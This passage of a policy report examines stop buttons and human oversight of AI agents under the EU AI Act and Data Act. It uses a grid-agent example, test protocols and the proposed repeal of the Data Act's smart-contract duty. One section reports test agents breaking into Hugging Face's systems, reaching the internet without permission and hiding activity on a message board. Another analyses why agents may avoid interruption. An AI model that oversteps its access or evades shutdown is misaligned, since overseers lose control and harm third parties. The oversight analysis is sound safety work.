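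Offering a bonus to the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference. Participants who had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a wrong one made fewer corrections. If a network company makes its engineers complete a long report after every stop, they may therefore stop the system less often, even when a stop is needed.

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead doctors as well. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms from 40 cases with AI suggestions that were deliberately wrong in 12 of the cases. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

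Two studies of pathologists found much smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) put the frequency of automation bias at about 7% and found that pathologists were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent but appeared to make the resulting errors worse. In a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and 12 readings met the strict definition of harm from adopting its error.

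These percentages measure different things, so they shouldn't be used to rank the professions. They fit the conclusion of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that the strength of automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. The pathologists tended to keep their first assessment, which also suggests a simple precaution. The engineer could estimate the evening's peak before seeing the agent's forecast, then compare the two.

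### From checking answers to watching an agent

Most of this evidence concerns people who receive a finished answer and decide whether to accept it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks. Operators in grid control rooms have so far worked in a similar way to the people in this evidence. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), AI decision support in these control rooms was still at an early stage, and one of the first tools in use offered operators several plans for relieving congestion.

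The grid agent sends its commands without waiting for approval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that approving each action is inherently impossible when an agent plans and acts over a long task. The engineer has to monitor a stream of commands and step in when something looks wrong, which is probably harder than judging one answer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security research, finds that opacity, speed and delegated autonomy make it harder to intervene in critical infrastructure, so someone with nominal authority may lack effective control during an incident.

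*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing an automated system erodes the abilities that oversight requires. An engineer who has watched the agent handle every winter peak for three years may no longer know what a normal evening looks like without it. The network company could counter this by having engineers manage the transformer without the agent on some mild evenings, though control would be slightly less precise on those evenings.

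In a 2026 commentary on the Act, Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, examines what Article 14 means by "effective" oversight. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises her analysis, which organises the requirements around the overseer's authority, comprehension of the system and working environment. For the grid agent, comprehension would include knowing why the agent might act before the peak, and the environment would include how many other screens the engineer has to watch. An engineer who has full authority to stop the agent but must also monitor six other systems meets only part of these requirements.

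Fink thinks people are poor at checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs but better at other tasks, such as hearing a person affected by a decision. She therefore wants the goals of oversight to be defined in advance and matched to what people do well. She also warns against weakening other safeguards because a human is present. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise says that merely including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes.

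The Act's safeguard against automation bias is weak. Article 14(4)(b) requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of this bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to display a warning. Article 14 also places the awareness duty on the provider, although the deployer controls many causes of the bias, including workload and the working environment. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the provision should be read as requiring measures that reduce the bias. That reading serves the purpose of Article 14 better, but it stretches the words "remain aware".

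They also warn that correcting the bias could make people distrust good outputs. An engineer who overcorrected would stop the grid agent on evenings when it was working well, leaving some homes colder than necessary.

### What a stop is worth when people notice late

The experiments cast doubt on the idea that a person will reliably catch a subtle fault in time. They weaken the case for a stop button less, because a person needs only enough suspicion to justify halting the system, not a diagnosis. Some faults also become obvious even when their cause remains unclear.

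The provider can also make hidden faults easier to see. In the coding experiment, participants dealt readily with errors that a failed check exposed, although they needed a passing check to finish. A meter on the transformer, independent of the agent, would give the engineer in the control room a similar signal. If the agent forecasts 9.5 MW and the meter reads 10.3 MW, the engineer can tell that something is wrong without inspecting the model. The provider could also let such a signal trigger the stop automatically.

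Sometimes the reason to stop the system comes from someone else. A household may phone to complain that its heating is off, or a battery manufacturer may issue a warning. Without a stop function, the network company could not act on this information quickly.

A late stop still limits the harm. A simple formula gives the expected loss between the start of a fault and the moment the system halts:

**Exposure = actions per minute × (detection time + decision time + halting time) × average loss per action**

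Detection time runs from the first faulty action until a person or device detects a problem. Decision time runs from then until someone orders the stop. Halting time runs from that order until the last faulty action has taken effect, which may be well after the stop button lights up.

Suppose corrupted readings make the grid agent overestimate the load on a mild evening. It turns down heat pumps unnecessarily, and the network company owes households an average of €2 for each command. The engineer notices after 20 minutes and takes five minutes to decide to stop the agent, which needs ten seconds to halt. At 60 commands a minute, the agent sends 1,510 faulty commands, so the exposure is €3,020.

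| Change to the example | Faulty commands | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,510 | €3,020 |
| Detection takes 10 minutes instead of 20 | 910 | €1,820 |
| Decision takes 1 minute instead of 5 | 1,270 | €2,540 |
| Halting is instantaneous | 1,500 | €3,000 |
| The agent sends 30 commands a minute instead of 60 | 755 | €1,510 |
| A five-minute queue keeps running after the stop | 1,810 | €3,620 |

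A provider that spends its whole budget on a faster button would save the company €20. Better monitoring would save €1,200, and a cap on the command rate would save €1,510. But with the cap, the agent would need more than two hours to reach all 4,000 devices and could not respond as quickly to a sudden rise in load.

The data-purchase contract pays only once an hour, so deliberating for an extra half-hour lets through at most one more payment. A smart contract that paid every second would need monitoring much more like the agent's.

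The formula assumes that each action does about the same damage and that the damage adds up. But a transformer may tolerate a small overload for half an hour and then fail, so the last few commands can do far more damage than the first thousand. A single command may also be disastrous, in which case no stop can act early enough and the provider has to prevent the action instead. The formula is more useful for comparing designs than for predicting the loss in a particular incident.

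It also helps to decide how likely a fault must be before the engineer stops the agent. If a needless switch to the fallback schedule costs €150, and letting a real fault run for another 25 minutes costs €3,000, stopping is worthwhile once the probability of a fault exceeds about 5%. A good safe state makes a mistaken stop less costly, so the engineer can act on weaker evidence. The threshold would be higher on a very cold evening, when the schedule might leave the transformer overloaded.

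### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost control of the software that routed its share orders. The software was scripted and contained no AI. According to Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of Knight's servers. An old function on that server split customers' orders into smaller ones. Years earlier, Knight had moved the instruction that made it stop once the original order was filled, and had never retested the function.

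According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the software sent millions of orders to the market over about 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders, and completed more than four million trades. Knight ultimately lost more than $460 million on the shares it had not meant to buy or sell.

Knight made four million trades in 45 minutes, or about 89,000 a minute, and lost an average of $115 on each. That is a loss of about $10 million for every minute of delay. If the loss had built up evenly, a stop after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million. In fact it built up unevenly, because Knight still had to dispose of the shares afterwards. The calculation also starts from the known total, so it could not have predicted the loss.

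Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the routing software, but Knight had not designed those emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Once trading began, staff tried to diagnose the fault while the software was running. One attempted repair removed the new code from the servers where it was working correctly, which made the problem worse.

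In the formula's terms, detection and decision took up most of the 45 minutes. The staff needed permission and a procedure to halt the system before diagnosing the fault. According to the SEC (2013), Knight lacked adequate safeguards and had not adequately reviewed how well its controls worked. Knight paid $12 million to settle. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* lists, among its points for other brokers, controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

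The case also weakens the contrast between the two regulations. A script makes it possible to list the stop conditions, but someone still has to write the list and keep it working. Knight's software once had the right condition, a limit on the total quantity, but a change elsewhere in the code stopped it from working. A smart contract vendor who relies on the script being fixed runs a similar risk, because the software around it may change.

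### OpenAI's agents in 2026

Detection can take much longer when an agent does something that nobody expected. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to solve their evaluation tasks. OpenAI dates the compromise to 11 to 13 July in its technical report. It detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July, eight days after the compromise began. It started containment on 20 July and disclosed the incident on 21 July. The grid agent would send 691,200 commands in eight days.

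According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had already raised an alert on 27 June, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission.

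The failure in June was more in the decision than in the detection. The tool raised an alert and staff reviewed it, but they did not stop the evaluation, even though they knew that agents were behaving in a way nobody had authorised. Their choice is easy to criticise in hindsight, and a stop in June might not have prevented the July breach if later runs were responsible. But under a rule that unauthorised network access always halts an evaluation, staff would not have had to decide whether to stop.

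In another case, the agents' activity affected a German-language coding wiki. Researchers traced the activity back to mid-May and counted more than 15,000 edits, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident in which its AI agents*. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Fortune (2026) reports that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet; OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The company said it chose not to disclose the incident because it resembled ones it had already shared.

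An independent group called the Nightingale collective then identified further sites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had acted without authorisation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). People affected by an agent may notice its conduct before its operator does, or before the operator admits it. Article 14 provides only for the overseer to detect anomalies. The network company should therefore send heating complaints straight to the control room, where someone can stop the agent, as well as to the billing department.

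### Whether an agent has a reason to avoid the stop

Some AI models have interfered with attempts to stop or monitor them. Two theoretical results concern when an agent would have a reason to interfere and how its design could remove that reason.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, studies agents that learn from rewards. Interruptions change the rewards such an agent receives, so it may learn to avoid situations in which people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite being interrupted, it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions.

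Suppose the grid agent is still learning and can begin an evening by turning down either batteries or heat pumps. Without interruptions, beginning with batteries scores 10 and beginning with heat pumps scores 8. The engineer interrupts half of the evenings that begin with batteries, and those score 4. If the agent learns by averaging the scores it receives, it will value batteries at 7 and come to prefer heat pumps, because the engineer doesn't interrupt the evenings that begin with them.

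A method called Sarsa has this problem because it values a step by the action that actually follows it. Q-learning values a step by the best action available afterwards, whether or not the agent gets to take it, so it would keep valuing batteries at 10. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that a modified Sarsa can be. The proof requires the agent to keep trying all its options, so people cannot interrupt it every time from the start, but they can do so more and more often.

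A drawback of this result is that if the engineer interrupts the agent because its battery plan is bad, the agent does not learn from the interruption that the plan was bad. The provider has to correct the score. The proof covers only what an agent learns from being interrupted. It does not guarantee that a capable agent with a fixed goal will let someone switch it off, or that the switch works. The proof is for Q-learning and does not carry over to the methods developers generally use to train agents based on language models.

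*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, deals with an agent that can anticipate the stop. The agent has a plan whose value to the human is U, but it does not know U. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the plan and let the human decide. A human who knows U and chooses rationally will allow the plan if U is positive and stop it otherwise. The expected value of deferring is therefore:

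E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the best the agent can do by deciding alone. Deferring is never worse, and it is strictly better if the agent thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad.

For example, the grid agent may believe that a plan to cut heating early has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting alone has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent defers to an engineer who always judges correctly, the plan goes ahead only if it is good, so the expected value is 6, which is 4 more than acting alone.

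Real engineers make mistakes. If the engineer stops a share *d* of bad plans and wrongly stops a share *f* of good ones, deferring is worth 2 + 4*d* − 6*f*. Suppose the engineer catches 39% of bad plans, the rate at which participants fixed hidden errors in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. Deferring is then worth about 3.6 if the engineer never stops a good plan, and it beats acting alone as long as the engineer stops fewer than about 26% of good plans. Deferring to an overseer who misses most faults can therefore be worthwhile, but it may not be if the overseer also stops the agent at random.

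The agent's confidence matters as much as the engineer's skill. If the agent is certain that the plan is worth 10, it gains nothing by deferring to a perfect engineer and loses value by deferring to a fallible one. An agent that is certain but wrong has the same reason to bypass the engineer. A provider that wants the agent to accept being stopped should therefore not give it a fixed score that the agent treats as a complete account of what people want.

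The game does not account for the time a human needs to decide. An engineer cannot consider 60 proposals a minute, so the grid agent could defer to the engineer on a plan for the whole evening but not on each command. The game also assumes that the agent is trying to serve the human's interests, which an overseer may doubt when pressing the stop button. This is a reason to keep at least one stop mechanism beyond the agent's control, whatever its incentives.

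The data-purchase contract does not learn from being paused or compare the value of continuing with that of stopping, so its vendor only has to make the interruption function work and prevent unauthorised people from using it.

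## Testing the stop and declaring conformity

Before selling the grid agent, its provider has to show that the stop works, and the vendor of the data-purchase application has to do the same for the smart contract. Each company then signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for meeting the legal requirements. The AI Act sets out the steps that lead to the declaration, while the Data Act leaves most of them to the vendor.

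### Who assesses the agent

Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III assess their own products, a procedure called internal control. This covers the grid agent (point 2) and the credit-scoring agent (point 5), so neither needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The provider of a biometric system (point 1) may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise it must use a notified body.

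AI in regulated products, such as lifts, goes through the conformity assessment procedure in the product's own law. Some of these laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. The EU's amending regulation keeps that option, but only for manufacturers that have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's design requirements, including human oversight. Until such standards or specifications exist, manufacturers cannot use the option for products with high-risk AI.

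Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the three checks that make up internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines its technical documentation to assess whether the agent meets the design requirements. It also verifies that its development process and its monitoring after the sale match that documentation.

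Nobody outside the provider therefore has to test the stop button before the agent takes control of a transformer. This safeguard is weak because the provider is judging its own work and has a delivery date to meet. The usual defence of self-assessment is that there are too few qualified assessors. Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend outside assessment to points 2 to 8 of Annex III, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. In the meantime, the network company can make an independent test a condition of purchase.

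### What the provider has to document

The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the technical documentation to include an assessment of the oversight measures that Article 14 requires, along with test logs and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". If the provider has not applied harmonised standards, it must describe its own solutions in detail and list any other standards it used. For the grid agent, this means explaining why the stop closes the gateway before clearing the queue, what the fallback schedule does, and how the provider tested both.

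Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe the oversight measures to the deployer. They should explain the limits of the stop as well as its location on the screen. An engineer needs to know that the agent may send ten more commands after someone presses the stop button, and that the fallback schedule cannot protect the transformer if the unmanaged load goes above 11.5 MW.

Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically. It covers events that help to identify risks and monitor the system's operation, so a provider would struggle to justify not logging a press of the stop button, even though the article does not mention the button. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. AESIA also wants the system to record the action it proposed or carried out alongside the one the responsible person finally took. An auditor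 could then count how often engineers corrected the agent and check whether they were right.

The provider keeps the documentation and the declaration for ten years. If it later modifies the agent substantially, it must repeat the assessment. A provider that expects to replace the underlying model should therefore use the first assessment to describe the change and the stop tests it will run afterwards.

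### Monitoring, incidents and fines

Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on how the agent performs in use, following a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The EU's amending regulation requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk rules apply to the grid agent. The plan should cover every use of the stop, including drills, because no single engineer is likely to notice if the halting time rises from 8 seconds to 14 over a year.

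If a failed stop contributes to a serious incident, Article 73 requires the provider to report the incident to the market surveillance authority. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It is debatable whether the loss of one transformer is irreversible, since the network company can replace it. A cautious provider would send an initial report within two days and complete it later. Before informing the authority, the provider must not alter the agent in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Providers with equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws have to report fewer incidents under the AI Act.

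National authorities enforce the rules for the grid agent. The amending regulation gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, but it excludes critical infrastructure. If a model developer sold both a credit-scoring agent and a grid agent built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise the first and a national authority the second.

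An authority can demand the documentation and logs, test the system, and order the provider to correct or withdraw it. The authority can obtain the source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and other methods have proved insufficient. It will usually learn more about a stop from a live test than from the code.

Under Article 99, a provider that sells a high-risk system without a compliant stop risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A deployer that breaches its own obligations, for example by assigning an overseer who lacks authority, faces the same maximum. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, and the amending regulation extends this to somewhat larger firms, known as small mid-caps. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would therefore risk up to €3 million instead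 of €15 million. The amending regulation also adds fines for breaches of Article 25(4), so an agent builder and its model supplier can now be fined for failing to make the required written agreement.

### The vendor's assessment under the Data Act

Article 36(2) of the Data Act, in DATUREX's copy, requires the vendor to "perform a conformity assessment" and, once the smart contract meets the requirements, to issue an EU declaration of conformity. It does not prescribe a procedure, a list of documents or a period for keeping them. It also does not mention notified bodies, so the vendor can presumably assess its own contract.

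A vendor that never signs the declaration should still be responsible for compliance, because Article 36(1) requires it to ensure that its contracts comply. The vendor could argue otherwise because Article 36(3) makes it responsible for compliance "by drawing up" the declaration, but the Article 36(1) duty is separate, and the missing declaration would be a second breach.

A sensible vendor would borrow module A from Decision 768/2008/EC, the EU's general template for product laws. Module A is a form of self-assessment in which the manufacturer compiles technical documentation and signs a declaration. For the data-purchase contract, the documentation should identify the exact version of the deployed code, list every function that can move money and show that each one checks the pause flag. It should also name the key-holders and include the test results. If the code can't be changed after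 deployment, the vendor has to finish these tests beforehand.

Each member state designates the authorities that enforce the Data Act and sets the penalties, which must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. The Act sets no EU-wide maximum penalty for breaches of Article 36, so a vendor could face a much higher penalty in one country than in another for the same missing pause function.

### The state of the standards

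The presumption of conformity applies only once the Commission has published a harmonised standard's reference in the Official Journal. Even then, an authority can try to prove that the product does not comply. Companies may choose another solution instead of the standard, but they have to justify it themselves.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists human oversight as one of ten areas in which it has requested standards for the AI Act. The European standards bodies fell behind, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to have a small group of experts finish the six most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards available by the end of 2026. The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, has little chance of meeting that target, since the comment period listed on DIN's page ended only on 7 October.

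DIN's published table of contents gives some idea of what assessors will look for. The draft divides oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring. It has clauses on testing for automation bias and on when a provider may leave a measure to the deployer. The grid agent needs alerts and continuous monitoring, because reviewing its commands the next morning would not protect the transformer.

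Logs would provide much of the evidence that a stop worked, and standards for logging are slightly further ahead. Smith (2026) reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that an international standard had reached its final draft and a European one had gone out for comment. An international guide to human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, is also in preparation. The comment period stated in DIN's *Information technology* (2025) closed in February 2026. Such guidance can inform a provider's design but gives no presumption of conformity.

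The EESC's *Digital Omnibus*, an opinion from the EU's advisory committee of employers, workers and other groups, recommended tying the deadlines for high-risk systems to the availability of standards. The legislature set fixed dates instead, so the grid agent's provider must be ready by 2 December 2027 even if the human oversight standard is late again.

Work on a standard for smart contracts has not begun. Article 36(5) of the Data Act obliges the Commission to request one, but its request of July 2025 concerns Article 33, on the interoperability of data spaces, which are shared environments for exchanging data. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) lists seven documents. Three are harmonised standards, and these may support only Article 33. The European Union's standards bodies accepted the request on 7 July 2025.

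The planned standards will cover recording data-sharing agreements and auditing transactions, which may help a vendor show what its contract did, but they cannot create a presumption that the contract's stop complies. The Commission cannot create that presumption through common specifications either, because Article 36(6) allows these only after it has requested a standard for smart contracts and the request has not produced a suitable one.

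### What an assessor can use in the meantime

AESIA's December 2025 guide is the most concrete official help with Article 14, but its reference to the draft European standard is out of date. It directs readers to part 1 of prEN 18229, which now covers only logging.

AESIA lists 32 documents that the provider and deployer can prepare. They include the provider's manuals on interrupting the system and the deployer's record of how much autonomy it gives the system and who supervises it. The agency also expects the deployer to run acceptance tests before relying on the system, so a network company should not depend on the provider's test report alone.

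Its most useful proposal is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether its overseers notice. In AESIA's example, an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to notice and correct it. A test copy of the grid agent could order heat pumps to switch off in a care home that the network company has exempted. AESIA would confine this mode to test environments, because using it in live operation could cause real errors.

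The guide contains no time limits, pass marks or method for checking that the system has reached a safe state. An assessor could tick every item on the list and still approve a stop that leaves the transformer overloaded. The provider can fill part of this gap with the ISO/IEC specification on controllability and the stop categories from machinery law, and list them in its technical documentation. The provider still has to show by testing that its stop works.

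### A test protocol for the grid agent

Article 9(8) of the AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds they have defined in advance. The provider should therefore set the thresholds for the stop button before testing it. All the thresholds below are invented, and neither regulation contains such figures.

| Measurement | Method | Invented pass mark |
|---|---|---|
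| Time from press to halt | Compare the time of the press with the last command that reaches a device | 10 seconds or less |
| Commands sent after the press | Count them at the gateway, including queued commands and those of the subordinate agent | 10 or fewer |
| Transformer load during fallback | Read a meter that is independent of the agent | 10 MW or less from two minutes after the press until the schedule ends |
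| Open data payments | Pause the contract between a delivery and its payment, then compare balances with delivery records | No payment during the pause; the open batch settled when the two-hour limit expires; all €4,800 accounted for |
| Restart authority | Try to restart the agent from its own account, from an ordinary user's account and by rebooting the server | Only the authorised engineer succeeds, and the log shows every attempt |
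| Communication failure | Repeat the tests with the control room's main link cut, then with 400 devices offline | The backup route halts the agent within 30 seconds; offline devices adopt the schedule within five minutes |

The provider should first run the tests on a simulated network with 4,000 devices, where a failure does no damage. The network company can then repeat them on the real network on a mild evening, when the load would stay below 10 MW even if the fallback failed. Heat pumps draw less power in mild weather, so the live test will show a smaller reduction than the transformer needs in winter. The tester has to estimate the winter reduction from the number of devices that respond.

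That estimate reveals a weakness in the fallback schedule, which works only if almost every device responds. If only 95% of its 3,800 devices respond, the reduction falls from 1.5 MW to about 1.43 MW, and the transformer carries 10.07 MW on an evening with an unmanaged load of 11.5 MW. Cutting 420 watts per device instead of 395 would keep the load just below 10 MW with 95% responding, but homes would be slightly colder.

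One successful run is weak evidence that the stop works reliably. If the stop fails with probability *p* each time, the chance that it passes *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A stop that fails 14% of the time therefore still has a 5% chance of passing 20 runs in a row. For a stop that fails 1% of the time, it takes about 300 runs to make the chance of passing them all that low. Runs on that scale are feasible only in simulation, and they are informative only if they vary the load, the length of the queue and the moment the button is pressed, rather than repeating the same easy case.

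These tests start at the button press, so they do not measure how long an engineer takes to decide to press it. The network company can measure that time with forced-error drills on the test copy. Engineers who know a drill is under way will probably be more alert than usual, so the company should treat their times as a best case.

### How stops fail

The tests should take their evidence from the gateway, the devices and the independent meter, because the fault that makes a stop necessary may also corrupt the agent's own log. Each common failure leaves a recognisable pattern in those records:

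| Failure | What the results show |
|---|---|
| The button changes only the screen | The screen reads "halted", but commands continue at 60 a minute |
| The queue keeps running | Commands continue for five minutes after the press and then end abruptly |
| The subordinate agent survives | Commands to batteries end, but those to heat pumps continue |
| The stop relies on the model's cooperation | Halting times vary widely, and some runs never halt |
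| The fallback schedule does not start | Commands end on time, but the load rises by about 22.5 kilowatts a minute |
| Monitoring software mistakes the stop for a crash | Commands end, then resume without an engineer's approval |
| The stop uses the same connection as the agent | Normal runs pass, but the run with the link cut fails |
| A payment function ignores the pause flag | The contract's balance falls during the pause |

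A test that measured only the time to halt would miss the fallback and payment failures. It would also miss the unwanted restart if the tester stopped recording too early, so the tester should keep recording until the fallback schedule has ended and every device has returned to normal.

A later software change can also break a stop that passed every test at the time of sale. Knight Capital lost its order limit this way. The grid agent's provider should repeat the protocol whenever it changes the model, the gateway or the software around them, even if the change is too small to require a new conformity assessment. The network company should repeat the live tests each autumn, before the cold evenings when it may need the stop.

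## Why repeal of the smart contract duty has been proposed

The vendor of the grid agent's data-purchase application must currently provide a stop mechanism, but this duty may soon end. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed deleting Article 36 of the Data Act, 68 days after the article began to apply. The deletion would remove all five requirements for smart contracts, including the interruption provision, and the vendor's conformity assessment.

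### The Commission's reasons

The Commission gave its reasons in recital 16 of the proposal and, at greater length, in its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). It still calls smart contracts a promising way to share data and says Article 36 was meant to give their developers legal certainty, but it now thinks the article creates uncertainty instead.

Part of the uncertainty concerns scope. Companies told the Commission that Article 36 might cover ordinary software features that automate access to data, as well as many blockchain programs that nobody meant it to cover. The worry about ordinary software is well founded, given the dispute over gateways that keep tamper-proof logs. The worry about blockchain programs is weaker, because a program that sells tokens does not carry out an agreement to make data available. But the Data Act does not define a data-sharing agreement, and any program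 on a public ledger makes some data available to others, so a cautious lawyer might not rule out that Article 36 applies.

Recital 16, which the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) reproduces, concentrates on problems with the drafting. It cites the lack of harmonised standards, an ambiguous conformity assessment and key concepts without clear definitions. The concepts it names, "robustness", "access control" and "consistency with contractual terms", all come from the neighbouring requirements. It does not list "safe" or "reset", although the interruption provision uses both without defining them.

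The objection to the stop itself concerns public blockchains. In the working document, the European Commission argues that people trust these systems because nobody can alter their records and no single party controls them. It says a built-in stop, or special access for one actor, would weaken those features and could discourage developers. Blockchain developers were the most vocal critics of Article 36, and the "kill switch" was their main concern. In recital 16, the Commission more cautiously calls the stop "potentially incompatible" with such systems.

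The remaining reasons concern timing. Few organisations have used smart contracts to share data, and no common practice has emerged, so detailed rules might lock in particular technical choices too early. Many of those the Commission consulted accepted the aim of Article 36 but thought it premature. Member states also said that their authorities lacked the expertise to enforce it, and asked for a more flexible approach.

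### How well the evidence supports them

The European Commission concedes that it has no reliable estimate of what Article 36 costs or what deleting it would save. Vendors would presumably save something, because they would no longer have to build interruption and archiving functions, assess conformity or prepare the documents. But if few organisations use such contracts, few vendors bear those costs today. The economic case for repeal therefore depends on future products that Article 36 would deter, and the Commission gives no example of one in its explanation.

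The stop function is probably a small part of the compliance cost, because pausing a contract takes little code. Agreeing who holds the keys, testing the contract and documenting its conformity would take longer. The Commission could have proposed keeping the stop function and dropping most of the paperwork.

The proposal also came too early to draw on experience, since the Commission does not expect to evaluate the Data Act until 2028. The Commission is planning guidance on some of the Act's definitions, which could have clarified the scope of Article 36 without an amendment, though it would not bind a court. The complaint about missing standards is also awkward, because Article 36 requires the Commission to request them and it has not. The Commission could answer that a practice that barely exists cannot be standardised, but that argument supports postponing the duty more than deleting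 it.

When it discusses public blockchains, the working document does not clearly distinguish a blockchain from a program that runs on it. Article 36's stop requirement applies only to the program, and pausing the program does not alter the ledger.

The part of the objection about special access is stronger, because somebody has to hold the key that pauses the contract and everyone else has to trust that person. This is a serious drawback when strangers use a program precisely because nobody controls it. It matters much less to a network company and a data supplier that have signed an agreement and exchange meter readings over an ordinary network.

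### The case for keeping the duty

Brando Benifei, who was one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, wants to keep Article 36 unchanged. In the Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026), dated 5 June, his Amendment 36 strikes out the proposed deletion of the article, and his Amendment 7 removes recital 16. He argues that automated data sharing needs minimum requirements for security, interoperability, controllability and auditability, and that removing them all could leave a regulatory gap.

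The argument about interoperability is weak. None of the five requirements in Article 36(1) makes smart contracts work across platforms, and Article 33 deals with that subject separately.

The controllability argument, which corresponds to the interruption provision, is better. A company may not discover that a standard application it bought lacks a pause function until it needs one, and by then the vendor usually cannot add it. For the same reason, repeal would be hard to undo. If the EU deleted the duty now and restored it in five years, contracts deployed in the meantime without a pause function or an upgrade mechanism could not be fixed. This would matter for a contract covering ten years of readings, which would still be running, but hardly for contracts that last a day, like the grid agent's.

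Benifei accepts that legislators should deal with the legal uncertainty, but his amendments contain no new wording for Article 36. Vendors would still face the same undefined terms and vague conformity assessment. His text is only a draft, which the legal affairs committee can change or reject. Even if adopted, the opinion would not bind the industry and civil liberties committees, which are responsible for the proposal.

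### Where the proposal stands

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, has shown little sign of wanting to keep Article 36. It collected written comments from 16 governments in March 2026, and none commented on recital 16. France, Italy and Poland all commented on the recital just before it, which concerns public authorities' access to company data. The silence on recital 16 suggests that governments had other priorities, though it does not amount to support for the deletion.

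The Presidency of the Council of the EU, which chairs the Council's negotiations, issued a first compromise on the data rules on 15 April, according to a Council progress report. Recital 16 of its revised compromise text of 29 May kept the Commission's wording, including the case for eliminating Article 36. Governments were due to agree a position in late June. A group led by Germany asked for more time, and the item came off the agenda, according to the Czech trade association AAVIT.

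The Council agreed its negotiating mandate on 21 October and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026). The announcement's title refers to data protection, privacy and cyber reporting. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* likewise emphasises personal data, AI training and cookies. To find the Council's current position on Article 36, a vendor would need to check the mandate itself (document ST 14756/2026), because the May text was only an intermediate draft.

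Parliament is further behind. It had no position by 25 October, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). In December the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported that Parliament's negotiations had paused because its largest group, the centre-right European People's Party, was divided. Parliament needs a position before it can negotiate a final text with the Council.

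The companion proposal on the AI Act moved much faster. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June, just over seven months after the Commission made both proposals.

Vendors must comply with Article 36 until a repeal takes effect. The transitional rules and national law would determine whether authorities could still penalise earlier breaches after that.

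### Testing the reasons against the AI Act

Better drafting would address some of the Commission's reasons for repeal. The others are reasons against any duty to make smart contracts stoppable, at least for now. The table also shows which reasons would apply to the stop-button provision.

| Reason for repeal | What it counts against | Does it apply to the stop-button provision? |
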